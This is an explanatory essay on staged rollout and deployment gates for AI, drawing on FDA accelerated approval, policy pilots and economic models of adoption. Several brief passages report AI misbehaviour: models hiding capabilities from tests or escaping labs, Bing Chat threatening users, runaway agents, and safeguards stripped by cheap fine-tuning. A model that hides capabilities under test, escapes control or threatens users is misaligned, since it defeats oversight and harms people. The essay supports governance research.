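The FDA takes a similar risk with some medicines. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it introduced *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

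Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish testing it quickly. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. These figures leave out trials that finished late, so they don't show how often companies missed the date. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

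Many drugs also had less evidence behind them than patients might assume. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer treatments that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29 of the 46, some based on further early signs. But accelerated approval also gave patients with no other treatment years of access to the drugs that worked, so these results don't show that it was a mistake.

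Withdrawal could take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and companies must report their progress every six months. The agency also has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, and a company that does not pursue its trial diligently can face penalties. The requirement to start the trial before approval probably matters most, because a company waiting to sell its drug has a strong reason to comply. An AI regulator could similarly refuse a wider release until the developer's monitoring was running and the regulator could see the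 results.

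## Do the lessons of policy pilots apply to AI deployment?

Many of the policy pilots described earlier went wrong for political reasons. Ministers committed themselves before the results came in, neighbouring areas demanded the same money, and withdrawal became too expensive. AI developers and regulators should expect the same trouble to the extent that releasing a model resembles introducing a public reform. The table compares the two on six points, for a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

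| | Public reform | AI model | Is AI easier to pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting exposure | Usually by area or office | By account or by function | Easier |
| Reversing the step | Months or years, once staff and claimants have adapted | Hours, though users come to depend on it | Easier at first |
| Speed of effects | Often years | Days for common effects, unknown for rare or gradual ones | Easier for everyday effects, harder for the worst |
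| Stability of what is tested | Rules change now and then | Developers update models constantly | Harder |
| Effects on non-participants | Mostly local, through jobs and prices | Anywhere on the internet | Harder |
| What the decider gains from a good result | A minister's reputation | A company's revenue | Harder |

### Where AI is easier to pilot

A developer can pick its early users one account at a time, and it can withhold a single function, such as help with exploiting software flaws, while leaving the rest of the model available. British governments mostly had to pilot by area, and families just outside the boundary asked why they were missing out. Customers on a waiting list may complain too, but a private company does not owe them equal treatment.

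These advantages disappear once the weights leave the developer's control. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which spread without Meta intending it. CFG warns that someone could also steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided never to release.

AI models can also be withdrawn quickly. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours, whereas auditors saw no practical way back from Universal Credit. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and withdrawal could be harder once people rely on a model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up AI models even after it became clear that they harmed pupils' learning. Switching off one product would not bring back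 the old ways of setting and marking homework.

Some effects also take longer to appear than a trial lasts, so a short trial could make AI look either worse or better than it is. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that AI may make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but later give them more personal teaching. A new social media algorithm could instead look harmless in a short test and change behaviour more widely later.

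### Where AI is harder to pilot

A jobcentre may change how it runs a scheme during a pilot, but it seldom replaces the scheme every few weeks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that AI developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and expects the idea of a fixed model to become outdated if models start to learn continuously. He would therefore regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model. A regulator could still assess those practices when the models change.

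Customers also change the product, so what they use may be rather different from what the developer tested. CFG cites researchers who removed a model's safeguards through further training, which can cost as little as $200. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other software it works with.

Harm to outsiders is harder to trace in AI deployment than in a job scheme. Researchers studying job coaching in France could look in the same local job markets for people who had lost out, but the organisations that AI agents broke into during 2026 had no connection with the tests.

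The developer's financial interest is also larger and more direct than a minister's interest in being proved right. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large make any delay expensive. Commercial pressure can also affect the test itself. According to CFG, engineers had disabled an emergency brake on the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 because they worried that it would make the car look more hesitant than competitors' cars. A company also loses money if its product fails in public, and OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company weighs such losses against its own sales, and many of the people a model could harm are not its customers.

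Unlike a government piloting a benefit, an AI developer has competitors. If it delays a model, a rival may release an equally capable one, in which case the developer loses sales and the public gains little protection. This is a good argument for a gate that applies to every developer, but a weak argument for having no gate.

### The case for gates and the case for learning through use

Supporters of gates begin with irreversible harms. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision means being able to stop it beforehand, and that an organisation cannot be the only judge of whether its own system is safe enough. For now, they ask companies only to publish who inside and outside the company can stop a release, and they leave binding powers for a later contract or law.

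Some people inside the companies share these fears. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. In September 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached the narrower conclusion that stopping OpenAI's runaway agents in July was no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

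CFG thinks a gate just before release comes too late, because a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, or escape the laboratory before anyone decides whether to release it. It wants governments to define some systems as too risky to build. This would deal with harm during development, but officials would have to judge a system before anyone could test it.

The opposing view, known as *iterative deployment*, is that developers should release AI in steps and correct problems as they appear. OpenAI is its best-known advocate. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology and found the longer-term risks hard to imagine precisely. He still believed the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn".

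Bing Chat partly supports the claim that society learns about AI by using it. After Microsoft announced the AI search assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. Microsoft probably learned a good deal from the release, while other developers and regulators learned much less. How much society learns from use therefore depends on companies sharing what they find.

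Learning through use also works best when the first failures are small. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, by the statistical rule used earlier for AI accidents. Bing Chat's threats did little damage, so Microsoft could learn from them and carry on. If an AI system's first failure helped someone release a virus, its developer would learn a similar lesson far too late to prevent the harm.

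### Lost benefits and foreign competition

Other critics of gates worry more about the benefits lost through caution. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability. If AI rules had a similar effect, patients and workers would lose products they had never heard of, so they would have no reason to complain. A regulator, by contrast, can expect blame for any dangerous model it approves. The Medicare gate described earlier also favours caution.

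Ball also doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. But he accepts that society has a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse, and his list of possible safeguards includes giving models to the government for security tests before release. He mostly objects to having a single government agency run the system.

Some supporters of a slowdown worry about foreign competition too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote in September that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that stronger global agreements are unlikely. The same month, Altman said he agreed that the pace should slow, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction, though not yet the details. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have managed to check on each other before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed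 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

The precedent shows that enemies can accept inspection, but not that AI would be as easy to inspect as missiles. A missile is a large object in a known place, while a developer can copy a model's weights in private. Competition with China also does not justify every early release, because a developer could delay selling a model to the public and still let its own government use it.

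### What economic models conclude

Economists reach different answers about how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm and whether they can reverse the adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and if it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, even if few industries have switched. The best policy is therefore to start slowly, with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows.

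In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, costs each affected industry between one and five times its output, and leaves half of the industries that have switched unable to go back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower for the better technology here because the potential damage also grows, and because a short delay matters less when the eventual gains are so large.

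Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values, and small changes in them greatly affect the result. Under their formula, if only one industry in 20 could not stop using AI after a disaster, full adoption would take about 15 years at the lower growth rate. Anything that makes AI easier to withdraw therefore strengthens the case for faster deployment.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms left alone adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Firms may adopt in the wrong order too, because the most profitable uses can be the most dangerous. They suggest letting low-risk industries adopt freely while making the others wait until a set date. Their journal version (2024) again finds that adoption should be gradual.

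Gans replies that this result depends on learning about harm simply by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". If people can discover the harm only by using AI, delay teaches them nothing. His model has two periods. In each, full use of AI brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The wider the use in the first period, the more likely it is that any harm shows up, and full use is certain to reveal it. If the regulator can then withdraw AI, it should release AI to everyone at the start as long as the chance of harm is below

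(1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he sets out give a plus.) With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 49 per cent. If use taught the regulator nothing, it would be 33 per cent.

The answer changes if nobody can undo the release. With the same numbers, the regulator should then start with everyone only if the chance of harm is below about 21 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would do best to start at about 59 per cent of full use and expand if no harm appears.

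Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyber threats. His argument gives little support for rapid release when the possible damage is enormous. If d is 100 instead of 3, the prospect of learning raises the acceptable chance of harm only from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent, even if release is reversible. In a related paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that the best form of regulation depends critically on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

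Small trials also reveal little in his first model. If harm exists, releasing AI to 2.5 per cent of people has only a 2.5 per cent chance of revealing it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that small tests are more informative. In one version of their formula, if a test on 10 per cent of the population would be certain to provide the information, a test on 2.5 per cent would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Both assumptions can be right for different harms. A few thousand people were enough to measure how well models persuade, whereas the chance of seeing even one rare accident rises roughly in proportion to use.

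Guerreiro and colleagues then ask whether a government could skip the gate and make developers pay for the harm they cause. This works if developers and society agree about the risks. But suppose a developer would earn £50 million from a model and expects it to do £20 million of damage, while society expects £100 million. The developer will release the model even if it must pay for all the damage. The government could instead tax expected damage in advance, but the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

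They conclude that the regulator should first decide whether to allow full release or require a limited test and, if it requires a test, use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the model. They were more favourable to liability in an earlier version (2023), which found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap.

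The newer result relies on the convenient assumptions that there is only one developer and that release is reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's view of the risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same two-stage system will block good models. As evidence that the idea is practical, they note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain introduced the first in 2015.

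In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that expansion is irreversible and that learning can come both from use and from waiting. They find that a regulator who knows less than the company should limit how far the company may expand by each date, and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. Of all the policies they consider, this one has the best worst-case result. It works because the company in the model gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. If such a company chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits everyone.

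This is close to a rollout with stage gates, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their regulator would never have a reason to abandon the policy halfway. But their regulator cares only about society's welfare. The minister who announced Individual Budgets before the trial had finished also had a reputation to protect, and none of these models includes that motive.

### Who has to bring the evidence?

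A gate needs a rule for inconclusive results, and that rule can decide the outcome. In the biology trial described earlier, the AI models might have made novices slightly less successful or more than twice as successful. Those models would have passed if a regulator had to prove harm before restricting them, but not if developers had to prove safety.

Many people want those who propose restrictions to bear the burden of proof. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should hold the risks behind a "highly committal" policy to a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must be based on empirical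 evidence.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and the technology industry pays for much of the research. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more proof to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article did not list, though a general note that some of them had such ties was added later. These ties are a good reason to check the 17 researchers' argument closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

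Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do with a system, and *process* rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 aims, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

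The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and few people would put a duty to report incidents in that category. California later passed a law made up largely of such duties. A deployment gate is harder to classify because it combines a process rule, the duty to test a model, with a substantive power to block its deployment. Casper and colleagues' argument supports requiring the tests now, but the power to block needs a separate justification, such as the irreversible harm that other supporters of gates stress.

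Process rules also need evidence. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but they do not measure it. Ball warns that a threshold set for today's most advanced models will soon cover smaller firms that may struggle to comply. The effect on safety is also uncertain. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the records could be used against them in court, and a duty to keep records would counter that advice. But a company that must report every danger it finds may search less thoroughly, unless the law also says which tests it must run.

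### Could governments pilot the rules?

Ball wants different approaches to AI governance to compete. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Legislators could then see which body's standards worked best. But this comparison could have a weakness similar to that of voluntary Medicare pilots, because the most careful companies might choose the strictest body and make its rules look more effective than they were.

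Assigning companies to rules by lottery would not help much, because so few of them build frontier models. With six companies, as with six pilot areas, even a perfect result would not be statistically significant. Comparing states is no better, because developers usually release the same model nationwide. A California rule that makes the model safer also protects people in Texas.

Trials are more practical where there are more units to compare. If a rule on AI in hiring covers thousands of employers, a government could phase it in for them in random order. It could also randomly choose which minor model updates get a full review, then count the serious faults that users find in each group during the first month.

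A process pilot needs fewer companies. The American government's voluntary reviews could show how long it takes to examine a model and how often reviewers find something that changes a release. That would help Congress choose between a 30-day deadline and a longer one. But officials would have to publish the timings and findings for the public to learn from them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues favour starting with one small rule and adding others later. They examined 50 older ways of holding people to account, from football referees to the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The list leaves out small rules that achieved nothing and disappeared, so it cannot show how often this approach succeeds. Starting small may still work for a rule requiring companies to publish who can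 stop a release, since a legislature could easily repeal it if it proved useless. A licensing agency would be harder to close, because companies that already held licences would benefit from keeping new competitors waiting.
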